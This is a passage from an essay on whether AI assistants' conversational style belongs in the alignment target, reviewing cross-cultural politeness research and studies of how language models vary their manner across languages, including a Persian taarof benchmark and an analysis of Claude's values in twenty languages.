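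The word "goodbye" shows why the difference matters. It began as "God be with you", so it is evidence of what English speakers once cared about, but an atheist who says it is not praying. The strong claim is true of a phrase only if using the phrase gives somebody the good in question or takes it away. Often it does. If the assistant praises the bakery before it mentions the cash, the owner gets some encouragement and a slightly later warning. If it hedges, she has more room to disagree and is more likely to miss the danger. Whoever chose the default made that trade-off for her, whether or not they realized it. In other cases the phrasing makes no such difference. When a boss who would sack you for refusing says "You might like to finish this by five", you have no more freedom than if they had ordered you to.

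If only the weak claim is true, developers can use style as a clue to which advice to check. An assistant that always suggests and never instructs may have learned from people who prize autonomy, and it might favour autonomy too when a user asks whether to move abroad and leave elderly parents behind. Replacing "you might want to" with "you should" would not improve that advice. Daryani and colleagues report that models reflect the communication styles common in English-language text online and that, on moral questions, they favour individual freedom over tradition and community. These findings fit the weak claim but don't show that one pattern causes the other.

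If the strong claim is true, an assistant's phrasing is part of its conduct, and developers should judge it along with the advice. The claim looks right to me about whether criticism comes first or last, whether bad news is stated outright, and whether a recommendation leaves room to refuse, but wrong about "I hope this helps" and most exclamation marks.

Even where the argument is right, a company can choose openly without choosing one style for everybody. It could announce that its assistant adapts to each user's style, and explain what the assistant does until it has something to adapt to. The argument only rules out having a default without saying what it is or why. By that standard, OpenAI took a step backwards when it retired most of its written style guidance. USC Dornsife reports that Daryani and colleagues want developers to consult linguists, anthropologists and others who work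 with a range of communities, and to have reviewers judge answers by several standards instead of one.

### The objection that manners are only conventions

Giving praise before criticism may be a convention, like driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France. A community needs to share such a habit but could just as well have settled on the opposite one, and nobody infers from the driving rules that the British and the French have different values. If style is conventional in this way, we could learn nothing about an assistant's values from its style, and putting style in the alignment target would be a category mistake.

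An English-speaking manager who explains why she didn't simply order someone to redo a report will probably say that it would have been rude and, if pressed, that people don't like being told what to do. Goddard and Wierzbicka's scripts have the same structure, in which a rule about requests depends on a wider view about freedom. If the whole office switched to giving orders, people who hold that view would lose something they care about. By contrast, drivers in France keep to the right only because everyone else does, and if the whole country switched sides, they would be no worse off once the roads were repainted.

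People also read character into manners. *Would you like fries with your greeting?* (Times Higher Education, 2004) describes Cameron's essay on the ideals spread by therapists, counsellors and customer service trainers. By those ideals, a person who stays silent is closed and ungenerous, indirectness is "manipulative", and formality is a sign of authoritarian attitudes. Driving on the wrong side of the road, by contrast, may make someone seem dangerous, but it doesn't usually make them seem cold.

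This reply isn't conclusive. People are good at inventing reasons for habits they picked up as children. The argument can also be circular, if a linguist infers a value from a phrase and then uses the value to explain the phrase. Wierzbicka partly avoids this, because she has evidence from outside the phrases, such as the popularity of Locke's book, and because separate parts of English grammar support the same conclusion. Stronger evidence would be a finding that the people who care most about autonomy also dislike blunt orders the most.

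Even if a habit such as opening with "Dear Madam" is only a convention, developers can't pick any default they like. A convention, like driving on the left, only works among people who share it. And once a community uses a greeting to show respect, leaving it out can seem disrespectful, however arbitrary the words are. Conventions are still easier to handle than values, because developers don't have to defend "Dear Madam" on ethical grounds and only need to know where people expect it.

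### The objection that cultures have no essence

Another worry is that talk of a culture's values, as in "Anglo culture values...", can turn a loose collection of habits into a fixed essence and make anyone who lacks those habits look like a defective member of the culture. Oliver made a related complaint about Edward Hall's labels for whole nations. A developer who takes such labels too seriously may build an assistant that gives hints to every user in Tokyo and orders to every user in Berlin.

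Wierzbicka grants that cultures are not "immutable essences" and have no clear borders. But she argues that anyone who reduces them to countless overlapping groups misses something that bilingual people know from living in two languages. She adds that immigrants need to learn the local norms to do well, and that denying these norms exist doesn't help them. She is a native Polish speaker herself, and in the acknowledgments of *English* she thanks her husband for making her prose sound a little more "Anglo", which she glosses as "reasonable" and "dispassionate".

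Goddard and Wierzbicka claim only that people in a community know its scripts and use them to interpret one another, even if they personally reject them. This is more believable than a claim about what all Australians value, but it makes a script hard to refute. An Australian who says she likes blunt orders counts as someone who knows the script but disagrees with it, and it is unclear how many such people it would take to show that the script was wrong.

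Culture may also be the wrong label for some of what assistants do. Cameron argues that the most salient features of call centre style signal femininity rather than nationality. On her account, companies want smiling, expressive, sympathetic talk because people associate it with women and caring, and they demand it from men as well. She heard of American restaurant workers who hated performing a scripted farewell that included a cheery wave, which the men eventually turned into a sort of salute. Hultgren's abstract for *Building rapport with customers across the world* describes the style as more commercially than culturally marked, even though call centres originated in America. If the same is true of assistants, "Great question! I'd be happy to help" comes more from customer service than from American culture.

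The argument for putting style in the alignment target still holds after this correction, because none of its premises is about nations. It assumes only that conversational norms rank some values above others and that people disagree about the ranking. A nurse and a sales manager in the same town may disagree about it as much as a Dane and an American do. But if an assistant's default manner comes from customer service, a developer can't make it Danish by translating it, because Hultgren found that call centres in Denmark already prescribed that manner in Danish.

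## How far conversational norms differ between cultures

The argument for including style in the alignment target depends on communities actually disagreeing about how to talk. Many people believe they do, and describe Germans as blunt, Americans as effusive and Japanese colleagues as reluctant to say no directly. Linguists and psychologists have been testing such beliefs since the 1980s. Some of the differences they have found are part of a language's grammar, while others are differences between group averages that are too small to reveal much about any one speaker.

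### Requests and apologies

The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project compared how people in different countries ask for things and say sorry. (A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising or apologising.) Its researchers mostly used short written dialogues with a line missing. A participant might read that a flatmate has left the kitchen in a mess, and then write down what they would say. The researchers placed each request on a nine-step scale of directness, grouped into three levels:

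- Direct: "Clean up the kitchen."
- Conventionally indirect: "Could you clean up the kitchen?" This is literally a question about ability, but nobody takes it as one.
- Hints: "The kitchen's in a bit of a state."

*Cross-cultural pragmatics* (Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper, 1989) collects studies from the project. The middle level was generally the most common. According to *request strategies across languages* (2013), an online overview, it accounted for over half of the requests in Hebrew and Argentinean Spanish, and a much larger share in Australian English. CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Australians also softened their requests more than speakers of Hebrew, Argentinean Spanish or Canadian French. One of its examples begins "I was wondering if you could possibly present your paper next week".

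So these communities favour the same way of asking but differ in how often they use it. Where direct requests are common, people are less likely to find them rude, and someone who moves from Tel Aviv to Sydney could offend people with a request that was unremarkable at home.

Chalupnik's *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English* reports that Spanish, Greek, Polish, Russian and Hebrew have a reputation among linguists for direct requests. But how directly people make requests also depends on the situation. In *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, Ogiermann (2009) gave English, German, Polish and Russian speakers a scenario that many earlier studies had used. Linguists had claimed that Polish and Russian speakers could make only limited use of questions as requests, but in this scenario the four groups largely agreed on the conventionally indirect form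 and differed in the words and grammar they used to soften it.

People taking fill-in-the-gap tests may write what they think they ought to say. But the tests put everyone in the same situation, which makes them better evidence than travellers' anecdotes.

The results also complicate Edward Hall's contrast between high-context and low-context communication. "Could you clean up the kitchen?" is indirect in form, but the hearer doesn't have to infer what is being asked, so Australians who ask this way are indirect by the project's measure and explicit by Hall's. A single scale from direct to indirect cultures can't represent both facts, and a developer who used one would have to decide whether "indirect" meant adding "could you" or dropping hints. Hall also ranked whole cultures without a measurement that others could repeat, so there is no good way to check his ranking.

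Apologies are different again, because hinting at one doesn't make it more polite. *On Apologising in Negative and Positive Politeness Cultures*, a book about English, Polish and Russian, raises this as one of its objections to Brown and Levinson. Speakers of the three languages also differ on what counts as an apology, so one user might take an assistant's "I'm sorry for the confusion" as an apology and another as a way of avoiding one.

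### Rank and forms of address in Japanese

English speakers can tell anyone at all that today is Saturday without deciding how formal to be. Japanese speakers can't. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto gave three everyday versions of the sentence:

- *Kyoo wa doyoobi da*
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi desu*
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu*

In Japanese, "today is Saturday" can end in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on the relationship between the speaker and the hearer. *Da* suits a close friend, *desu* a colleague or a stranger, and *degozaimasu* perhaps a customer in an expensive shop. No version is neutral, because leaving out the polite ending is itself casual. An assistant answering in Japanese has to choose one before it knows who is asking.

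Brown and Levinson treated politeness mainly as a way of softening threats to face. This does not easily explain politeness in a statement like "Today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face. In *Reexamination of the universality of face*, Matsumoto (1988) questioned whether their account of face fitted Japanese at all. She thought that Japanese speakers were concerned with their position in relation to others, and that the wish to protect a private territory was foreign to them.

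Sachiko Ide, another Japanese linguist, drew a broader distinction between two kinds of politeness. In "volition", a speaker chooses a strategy such as joking or seeking agreement. In "discernment", or *wakimae* in Japanese, the speaker recognises the ranks and roles involved and uses the form that social convention expects. Ide and her colleagues argued that discernment dominates in Japanese and volition in American English. Many critics also share Goddard and Wierzbicka's complaint that the theory is too Anglo. Haugh (2005) found that the great majority of the critics he surveyed, many specialists in other languages, made much the same complaint about its emphasis on autonomy.

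One of Matsumoto's main examples was the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people use when they are introduced. It means roughly "please treat me favourably". She read it as a request, and therefore an imposition, that nevertheless shows deference. If she was right, Japanese deference can't consist in avoiding impositions, contrary to what Brown and Levinson's theory implies.

Pizziconi replies in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* that the greeting's grammar counts against this reading. Its humble verb form is normally used only for actions that benefit the listener. A student can use it to offer to write down the class's email addresses for a teacher, but it sounds odd in an offer to write an essay, because the essay is for the student's own good. The word *doozo* also turns requests into invitations, so "open the window" becomes something like "feel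 free to open it". Pizziconi concludes that the greeting is a ritual compliment to the other person's standing and a clear case of positive politeness.

Pizziconi also shows that Japanese speakers do respect one another's territory. They can phrase a railway platform warning to stand back as a request, or a criticism as a question. The rules about rank leave speakers some choice, since dropping an honorific can create closeness. Pizziconi sees the real differences in what counts as losing face and how openly people need to attend to face.

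Pizziconi's reply weakens the claim that Japanese speakers don't mind impositions, but it doesn't refute the Saturday example. Some Japanese scholars have tried to defend Brown and Levinson by pointing out that a superior has more power, which increases the threat in their formula. But as Pizziconi objects, that doesn't explain why a remark about Saturday should count as a threat at all. Speakers are still obliged to mark the relationship, whatever the psychological explanation.

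Americans also adjust their politeness to the person they are addressing. *Judgments of Politeness in L2 Acquisition*, which examines Japanese learners of English, finds that Japanese and English speakers give different weight to age, status and familiarity, and that learners carry over some Japanese habits, especially about age. Sato (1989), in *Politeness Strategies in American English Telephone Dialogues*, treated both respect and friendliness as parts of American politeness, but noted that Japanese speakers don't count friendliness as part of politeness. By that standard, "Let's fix two things before you open" could be likeable but not polite. Other communities have elaborate rituals, such as Persian taarof, in which people may refuse an offer they intend to accept.

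### Enthusiasm and calm

Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, studies "ideal affect", the feelings people want to have rather than those they do have. Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) reported in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* that European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement and similar states more than Hong Kong Chinese did.

In *Influence and Adjustment Goals*, Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) tested whether cultures differ in the feelings people want because they differ in how much people want to influence others or adjust to them. They asked 225 European American, 198 Asian American and 145 Hong Kong students to rate from 1 to 5 how often they would ideally like to feel "excited", "calm" and other feelings. The students also rated how much they cared about influencing other people and adjusting to them. The European Americans valued excitement more and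 calm less than the Hong Kong students did. Their stronger wish to influence others statistically accounted for the difference in excitement, and their weaker wish to adjust accounted for part of the difference in calm. From this survey and three experiments, the team concluded that these goals shape the feelings people want, both within and between cultures.

These are group averages, and the groups overlap a great deal. The usual measure of a gap, *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, *d* also gives the share of the two curves that overlaps, and the chance that a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other:

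$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi(-d/2), \qquad \text{chance} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$$

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The results for the European American and Hong Kong students are as follows.

| What students valued | Higher group | *d* | Overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling excited | European American | 0.27 | 89% | 58% |
| Feeling calm | Hong Kong | 0.39 | 85% | 61% |
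| Adjusting to others | Hong Kong | 0.66 | 74% | 68% |
| Influencing others | European American | 1.08 | 59% | 78% |

Someone who guessed that the American in each pair would value excitement more would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last row shows a larger difference, but answers to the questions about influence weren't very consistent with one another in Hong Kong, so it deserves some caution. The researchers also excluded outliers and recruited only European Americans whose parents had grown up in the United States. Both steps probably make the groups look more distinct than the populations they came from.

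The raw averages don't fit the stereotype either. Both groups wanted calm more than excitement, and the European Americans rated calm higher than the Hong Kong students did (4.07 versus 3.88 out of 5), as well as excitement (3.73 versus 3.20). The Hong Kong students scored higher on calm only after the researchers adjusted each student's answers for how that student used the whole scale. There is good reason to make this adjustment, because some groups use high numbers more freely than others, but the finding about calm depends on it.

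*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 data sets collected between 2002 and 2023, covering 31,034 people. European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did, and this difference has lasted better than the difference in how much the two groups value calm. Earlier studies disagreed about calm, with some finding that European Americans valued it more than East Asians did, and the combined data showed that European Americans came to value it more over the years. East Asian groups also differed from one another.

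The contrast between valuing excitement and valuing calm doesn't divide the West from everyone else. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk*, which compares Japan with Brazil, describes Latin American settings as valuing excitement over calm, because lively expression helps people get on with one another. It is plausible that someone who values excitement will like being told "a wonderful idea!", but wanting to feel excited isn't the same as wanting enthusiastic wording, and none of these studies measured how people want a business plan criticised.

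### "Quite" in Britain and America

People who share a language can interpret the same words differently. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) showed short scenes to 23 British and 26 American participants. In one, Amy thanks Lisa for some tips on baking bread by saying, "You've been very helpful." Participants rated how helpful Amy had found the tips. They also rated a version without "very", and the difference between the two ratings showed how much the word added. The researchers repeated this with "slightly", "kind of", "quite" and "extremely", and with seven adjectives.

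"Quite" had a weaker effect on the British participants than on the Americans, and "very" had a stronger one. Each difference was about 0.28 standard deviations, after adjusting for how each person used the scale. The other three words showed no reliable difference. The difference for "quite" appeared only with negative adjectives such as "difficult". If an assistant called the bakery's finances "quite worrying", a British owner might therefore be less worried than an American one.

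The researchers ran two more experiments to test whether British politeness explained the difference. In the second experiment, with 39 participants, a narrator described the tips as very helpful, so nobody in the scene had a reason to be polite. The gap for "very" closed, but the gap for "quite" remained. In the third, 40 participants rated how polite each remark was. British and American ratings were very similar, and the differences between them didn't help predict how people in the two countries had interpreted the words.

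The team then built a mathematical model of a speaker who weighs three considerations when choosing words *w* to describe a situation *s*:

$$U(w \mid s) = \phi_i\,U_i(w \mid s) + \phi_s\,U_s(w) - C(w)$$

U<sub>i</sub> is how well the words inform the listener, U<sub>s</sub> is how kind they are, and C is the effort of saying more. The two φ terms set how much the speaker cares about informing and being kind. The listener infers from the words what the speaker meant. If adding "very" takes effort, for example, the speaker presumably had a reason to add it.

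By one standard measure of fit, the best version of the model let everything differ between the two countries, but by a measure that penalises complexity more, the best version let only the meaning of "quite" differ. In every version, removing kindness made almost no difference. The experiments therefore support a difference between Britons and Americans in what words mean, and perhaps in how much they read into an extra word, more than a difference in how much they value politeness. The samples were small, and Machino and colleagues warn that treating each country as uniform may have hidden differences in politeness between regions and social groups.

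### National scores and differences inside a country

The best-known numerical measure of culture comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism. The scores were originally based on surveys of employees at one company, IBM, around 1970. They predict some behaviour. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people judged the length of a line after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Smith (2025), in *Which cultural dimensions predict variations in emotional conformity*, cites a 1996 analysis of many such experiments that found more conformity in collectivist cultures.

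But a single collectivism score can group very different communities together. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* reports that later researchers have distinguished several types of collectivism, with different psychological effects. Latin America and East Asia both tend to score as collectivist, yet they seem to have opposite preferences about excitement. A designer who relied on the score might make an assistant treat a user in São Paulo with the restraint meant for one in Kyoto.

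Researchers who compare or rank countries by questionnaire averages also need to check that a 4 means the same thing in each group. In the 2025 review, Tsai and colleagues tested 16 scales for this, and only five passed. The others probably failed because the groups had different habits in answering questionnaires. The researchers got similar results whether or not they corrected for these habits.

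National averages also hide differences between people in the same country. The 2025 review found that social class, age and gender were all associated with the feelings people value. In Hofweber's (2022) study of business emails written in English as a shared language, most senders made their requests directly, apparently to get the job done. Powerful employees were more direct than junior ones, so a manager may write more bluntly to her staff than to her own boss. Gender and language background altered this pattern.

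### Expectations and behaviour

People sometimes believe in cultural differences that don't show up in their own behaviour. Tsai recalls an early experiment in which European Americans and Chinese Americans both expected Chinese Americans to be more respectful towards older people. When they met older people in the laboratory, the two groups were equally respectful.

The claims that Japanese speakers have no private territory to protect, or that Poles and Russians just give orders, look like similar exaggerations. Differences in how often people soften a request are better established, and an experiment also found a difference between Japanese and American participants when they wrote emails without AI help. European Americans' preference for excitement is real but modest. The firmest differences are those required by grammar. Japanese speakers have to mark their relationship with the listener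 even when mentioning the day of the week, so the overlap with English speakers on whether to mark it at all is close to zero.

A user's language is therefore good evidence of which forms an assistant has to choose between, but their nationality is poor evidence of whether they want warmth or bluntness. There is least evidence on the bakery owner's problem because, as Chalupnik points out, most research on directness has been about requests, and much less has examined criticism. Linguists know more about how Australians ask a flatmate to clean the kitchen than about whether people in Warsaw want praise for their business plan before criticism.

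## Whose norms assistants follow today

One account of AI assistants' communication style is that it is Anglo-American everywhere, and that an assistant answering in Polish or Hindi simply translates it. Another is that the style varies by language, because each language brings out habits from the text a model has seen in that language. If the first account is right, changing the language of a conversation should change little apart from the words, and Americans and Britons should find the style familiar. If the second is right, changing the language should also bring the style closer to how local people would speak.

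### A free taxi ride

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying rather than thank him and get out. The driver is performing taarof, a Persian ritual in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, decline gifts while the giver insists, and play down compliments.

In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references, wrote 100 role-play scenarios by hand, and used GPT-4 to generate variations. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the results. The finished benchmark has 450 scenarios. Each specifies a setting and the roles of the user and the model, and ends with a line from the user.

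In 70% of the scenarios, Persian norms call for taarof. For example, if the boss gets up and offers an employee coffee, the employee should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be out of place. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, the CEO could seem disrespectful by refusing. These scenarios prevent a model from doing well by refusing everything.

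The models wrote their own replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each one met the expectation. The researchers gave GPT-4 the expected behaviour each time, so the judging didn't require expertise on Iran. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones in 94% of a sample of 50.

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. With the scenarios in English, their overall scores were between 52% and 56%, but this hides a lopsided result. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. (Heritage speakers are people with a family connection to the language.)

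| Who answered | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where directness was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models performed much like the non-Iranians. Gohari Sadr and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards Western directness. That is plausible, but anyone who had never heard of taarof might accept the free ride. The models did best in scenarios about gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing at first. They did worst with requests and compliments. Overall, they seem to behave more like an outsider who has read about several countries than like an American in particular.

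The usual politeness tools would have missed the problem. Intel's Polite Guard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is a courteous way to accept a free ride, but the passenger should have paid, and adding more thanks wouldn't help. Taarof is on the border between style and content, because correcting the reply means changing its answer from yes to no.

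Assistants don't receive offers such as taxi rides themselves, so the benchmark is more relevant to the messages they draft for people. Someone who asks for help replying to an Iranian client's generous offer could send a warm acceptance and never learn that the client expected a polite refusal first.

### The same scenarios in Persian

All five models improved when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% on scenarios where taarof was expected, above the heritage speakers' score on the standard version. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25, and the two smaller models gained 11 to 13.

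The researchers also deleted the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios, which made almost no difference to the three larger models. Prompting these models in Persian brought out a good deal of taarof, but telling them in English that the scene was in Iran did not. The single-manner account can't easily explain the effect of the language, but it does describe what an Iranian using these models in English at work would have got.

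Even the correct replies weren't always based on taarof. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of scenarios when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. When a female friend offered it the last seat on a crowded bus, a Claude model refused on the grounds that "Ladies should be offered a seat". The refusal was correct, but Persian norms call for it regardless of the friend's gender.

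Training fixed much of the problem, at least on this test. The researchers held back 105 scenarios and tried three methods on Llama 3. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised its score on taarof from 37.2% (29 of 78 replies correct) to 57.6%, and fine-tuning it on good answers raised the score to 59.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 79.5% (62 of 78) with a training set of 532 examples. That is close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The model's score where directness was expected also rose slightly, from 17 out of 27 to 19, so it hadn't improved by refusing everything.

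In one scenario, the model plays a footballer whose opponent praises the winning goal. Before training, Llama 3 responded that it was thrilled and that its team deserved the victory. After training, it called the goal a team effort and credited the opponents with fighting hard.

These gains probably overstate how well the trained model would handle taarof in Iran. GPT-4 wrote some of the training pairs and also graded the answers. The training and test scenarios draw on the same 30 types of taarof, so the model may have learned those types without learning when an Iranian would stop insisting. Real taarof can also go back and forth several times, while each scenario requires only one reply. Still, training on a few hundred examples improved a small model substantially, which suggests that the original failure had more to do with developers' training goals than with the limits of such a model.

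The taarof benchmark mainly uses offers and seating to test how assistants handle rank. For example, a student should leave the better chair to the professor, and a grandchild should leave the front seat of the car to the grandfather. A good score therefore wouldn't show that an assistant can choose the right level of formality in Japanese.

### Claude in twenty languages

Anthropic has studied a much wider range of languages, using real conversations instead of role-plays. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compared the values that Claude's answers emphasised in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. Its long list of values, including encouragement, accuracy, brevity and humour, came from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). That paper defined a value as a normative consideration that an answer states or demonstrates, which covers much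 of what this report calls communication style. Anthropic describes patterns in answers and doesn't claim that Claude holds the values as a person would.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds some details of the method.

1. The researchers took the 3,307 values on the earlier list and grouped those with similar meanings by hand, which left 339.
2. They sampled 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026 in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample was evenly split between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination.
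3. Sonnet 4.6 read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's answers. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
4. The researchers statistically removed the differences that task, topic and user values could account for. If Hindi speakers asked more often about family quarrels and English speakers about code, for instance, Claude could seem warmer in Hindi for that reason alone.
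5. They looked for values that tended to appear together in what remained. Warm answers were often encouraging too, and less often rigorous. This let them replace 339 separate measurements with a position on each of four axes.
6. They averaged those positions for each model and each language.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|---|
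| Warmth vs. rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Candor vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |

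The languages differed most on the first two axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language, joked more, and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives an example similar to the bakery one, in which two people ask for feedback on identical business plans, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and could end up with different ideas of how good the plan is.

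Claude's English answers were among the least warm, which is surprising on the single-manner account. If Claude were carrying American enthusiasm into other languages, its English answers should be among the warmest.

"Candor" on this axis means being open about one's own errors and uncertainty, so the Dutch result doesn't confirm the stereotype that Dutch people criticise others bluntly. Wierzbicka's counts are also a reason not to assume that Claude learned its candour from Dutch speakers. The nearest Dutch equivalent of "I think" was far less common than the English phrase, although one phrase can't show that Dutch speakers are less open about their doubts.

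Anthropic gives figures for the three models and calls the differences small compared with the variation between conversations. On the warmth axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigor. This gap of 0.27 happens to equal the one between European American and Hong Kong students in how much they valued excitement. By the same formula, a randomly chosen conversation with Sonnet 4.6 would be warmer than one with Opus 4.6 about 58% of the time. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in deference and caution was larger, at 0.38, which corresponds to about 61%. Choosing a different Claude model can therefore change the manner of the answers even if the user never changes language. All four axes together account for only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls.

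### What the labelling could miss

Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own answers and those of two other Claude models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed some labels manually and also tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. A labeller that works equally well in each language should give a conversation and its translation the same labels. Anthropic still couldn't rule out some bias between languages.

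Translation is also a limited test of that bias, because a translated conversation tends to keep the manners of the original and so reveals little about how the labeller treats text that follows local manners. Hindi, for instance, has a respectful form of "you" that people routinely use with strangers. A labeller that mistook this for special courtesy would rate Hindi answers as warmer than Hindi speakers would.

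The controls have a similar weakness. Sonnet 4.6 often mirrors the user's tone and formality, so if Hindi speakers write to Claude more warmly than English speakers do, some of the warmth in its answers may come from mirroring them. Anthropic controlled for the user values it had labelled, but a joke or a friendly greeting could influence the answer without showing up in those labels.

More warmth tended to come with less rigor, but on two of the axes, depth versus brevity and candor versus execution, both traits could appear in the same conversation. So although the Dutch answers were the most candid, they weren't necessarily bad at getting things done.

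Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages or how much of the variation is desirable. It suggests that conversational norms may play a part, but also that some languages have much less training data, or a different mixture of it, such as a larger share of professional writing. Training Claude to express consistent values may also work less well when data is scarce.

### How English speakers compare

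*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) reports an important difference between how Britons and Americans talk, so there may not be a single Anglo-American manner for assistants to follow. Zhao (2026) describes the difference more fully in a thesis with the same title.

In their scenarios, someone who has, for example, written a poem or given a presentation asks an acquaintance how it was. The acquaintance's true opinion ranges from zero to three hearts. The acquaintance may want to be informative, to make the person feel good, or both, and some scenarios include no goal.

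In the first experiment, the models had to choose "was" or "wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The larger models chose much as people had in an earlier study. When asked to be both honest and kind about a dreadful performance, both people and models preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". The models differed more when the scenario gave no goal. In this case, two developers' models had different defaults in the same language. GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when told to be informative, with a correlation of 0.99, while Llama 3.3 70B's answers were closest to those it gave when told to be both informative and kind.

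In the second experiment, 156 people in the United States and Britain wrote 624 replies in their own words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B wrote another 624. Zhao and Hawkins classified the phrases in each reply using Brown and Levinson's categories. People used more positive politeness, such as compliments, and less negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness, for better performances. The models also gave more compliments for better performances, but they kept hedging even when the acquaintance had liked the work.

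Hedged praise is hard to interpret. Zhao gives the example "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which might mean that the analysis has a weakness or might be how the assistant says that it is good. A bakery owner who gets such praise for her plan after fixing both its faults could spend an evening looking for a third.

The models' vocabulary was also more formal. They were more likely than people to write "fabulous" or "excellent" and less likely to write "awesome" or "great". Yet when another 156 people compared human and model replies, they preferred the models' in 66% of cases. The politeness strategies in preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that people liked the hedging itself.

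Classifying politeness is difficult, and the result depends on the researchers' judgement. Two models first labelled the phrases, but their labels matched exactly only 39.8% of the time, and the researchers then checked every label by hand. The overall difference between people and models was statistically clear but small. The experiment did not cover other languages, and the models date from 2024, like those in the taarof study. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 more often warned and critiqued, while Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed and joked, which suggests that the balance between distance and warmth varies considerably between models.

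Even so, "Anglo-American" is too broad a label for the models' style. The models stayed a little formal when giving good news, while Americans and Britons became more casual. The models' style is closer to how people write to clients, which supports Cameron's suspicion that a workplace style can be mistaken for a national one.

### Speaking from inside or outside a culture

If someone in Seoul asks what to bring to dinner with their partner's parents, an assistant could begin its answer with "In Korean culture, guests typically bring a gift", as if the user were visiting Korea. It could instead give similar advice the way a cousin would, by just saying "Take some good fruit, and hand it over with both hands".

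*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference using 376,350 subjective questions collected from Reddit forums associated with India, China, the Philippines, the United States, Korea, Russia and Turkey. Three fairly small models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, answered all the questions. Meta's model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether each answer, including its own, took an insider's stance, sounded human (by expressing empathy, for instance) and followed Grice's maxims for efficient conversation. A larger Llama model judged whether the answers generalised about groups.

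All three models mostly answered as outsiders. Mistral's model answered as an insider about 11 percentage points more often than the other two, and the models ranked in a fairly similar order across countries and topics.

An outsider's stance has some merit because it avoids false claims, such as an assistant implying that it has a family by writing "we always bring fruit." But an answer can start from local norms without such a claim, as the advice about using both hands does. Pawar and colleagues also told their judge not to decide on pronouns alone.

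They also found that insider answers were more likely to express empathy, validation or emotion. The link may be partly an artefact, because a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" could count towards both measures, and the same small Llama model judged both. Even so, an evaluator could mistake sympathy for local knowledge. For example, Claude's extra warmth in Hindi could make its answers seem well adapted to India whether or not people there would put things that way.

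The study can't show whether the models treated Americans as the normal case and everyone else as foreign, because the questions differed from country to country. Pawar and colleagues warn against direct comparisons for this reason. Nearly all the answers were also in English, and using Persian made a large difference to how models handled taarof. Korean questions answered in Korean might have produced fewer answers that read like guidebooks.

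### "I will catch you steadily"

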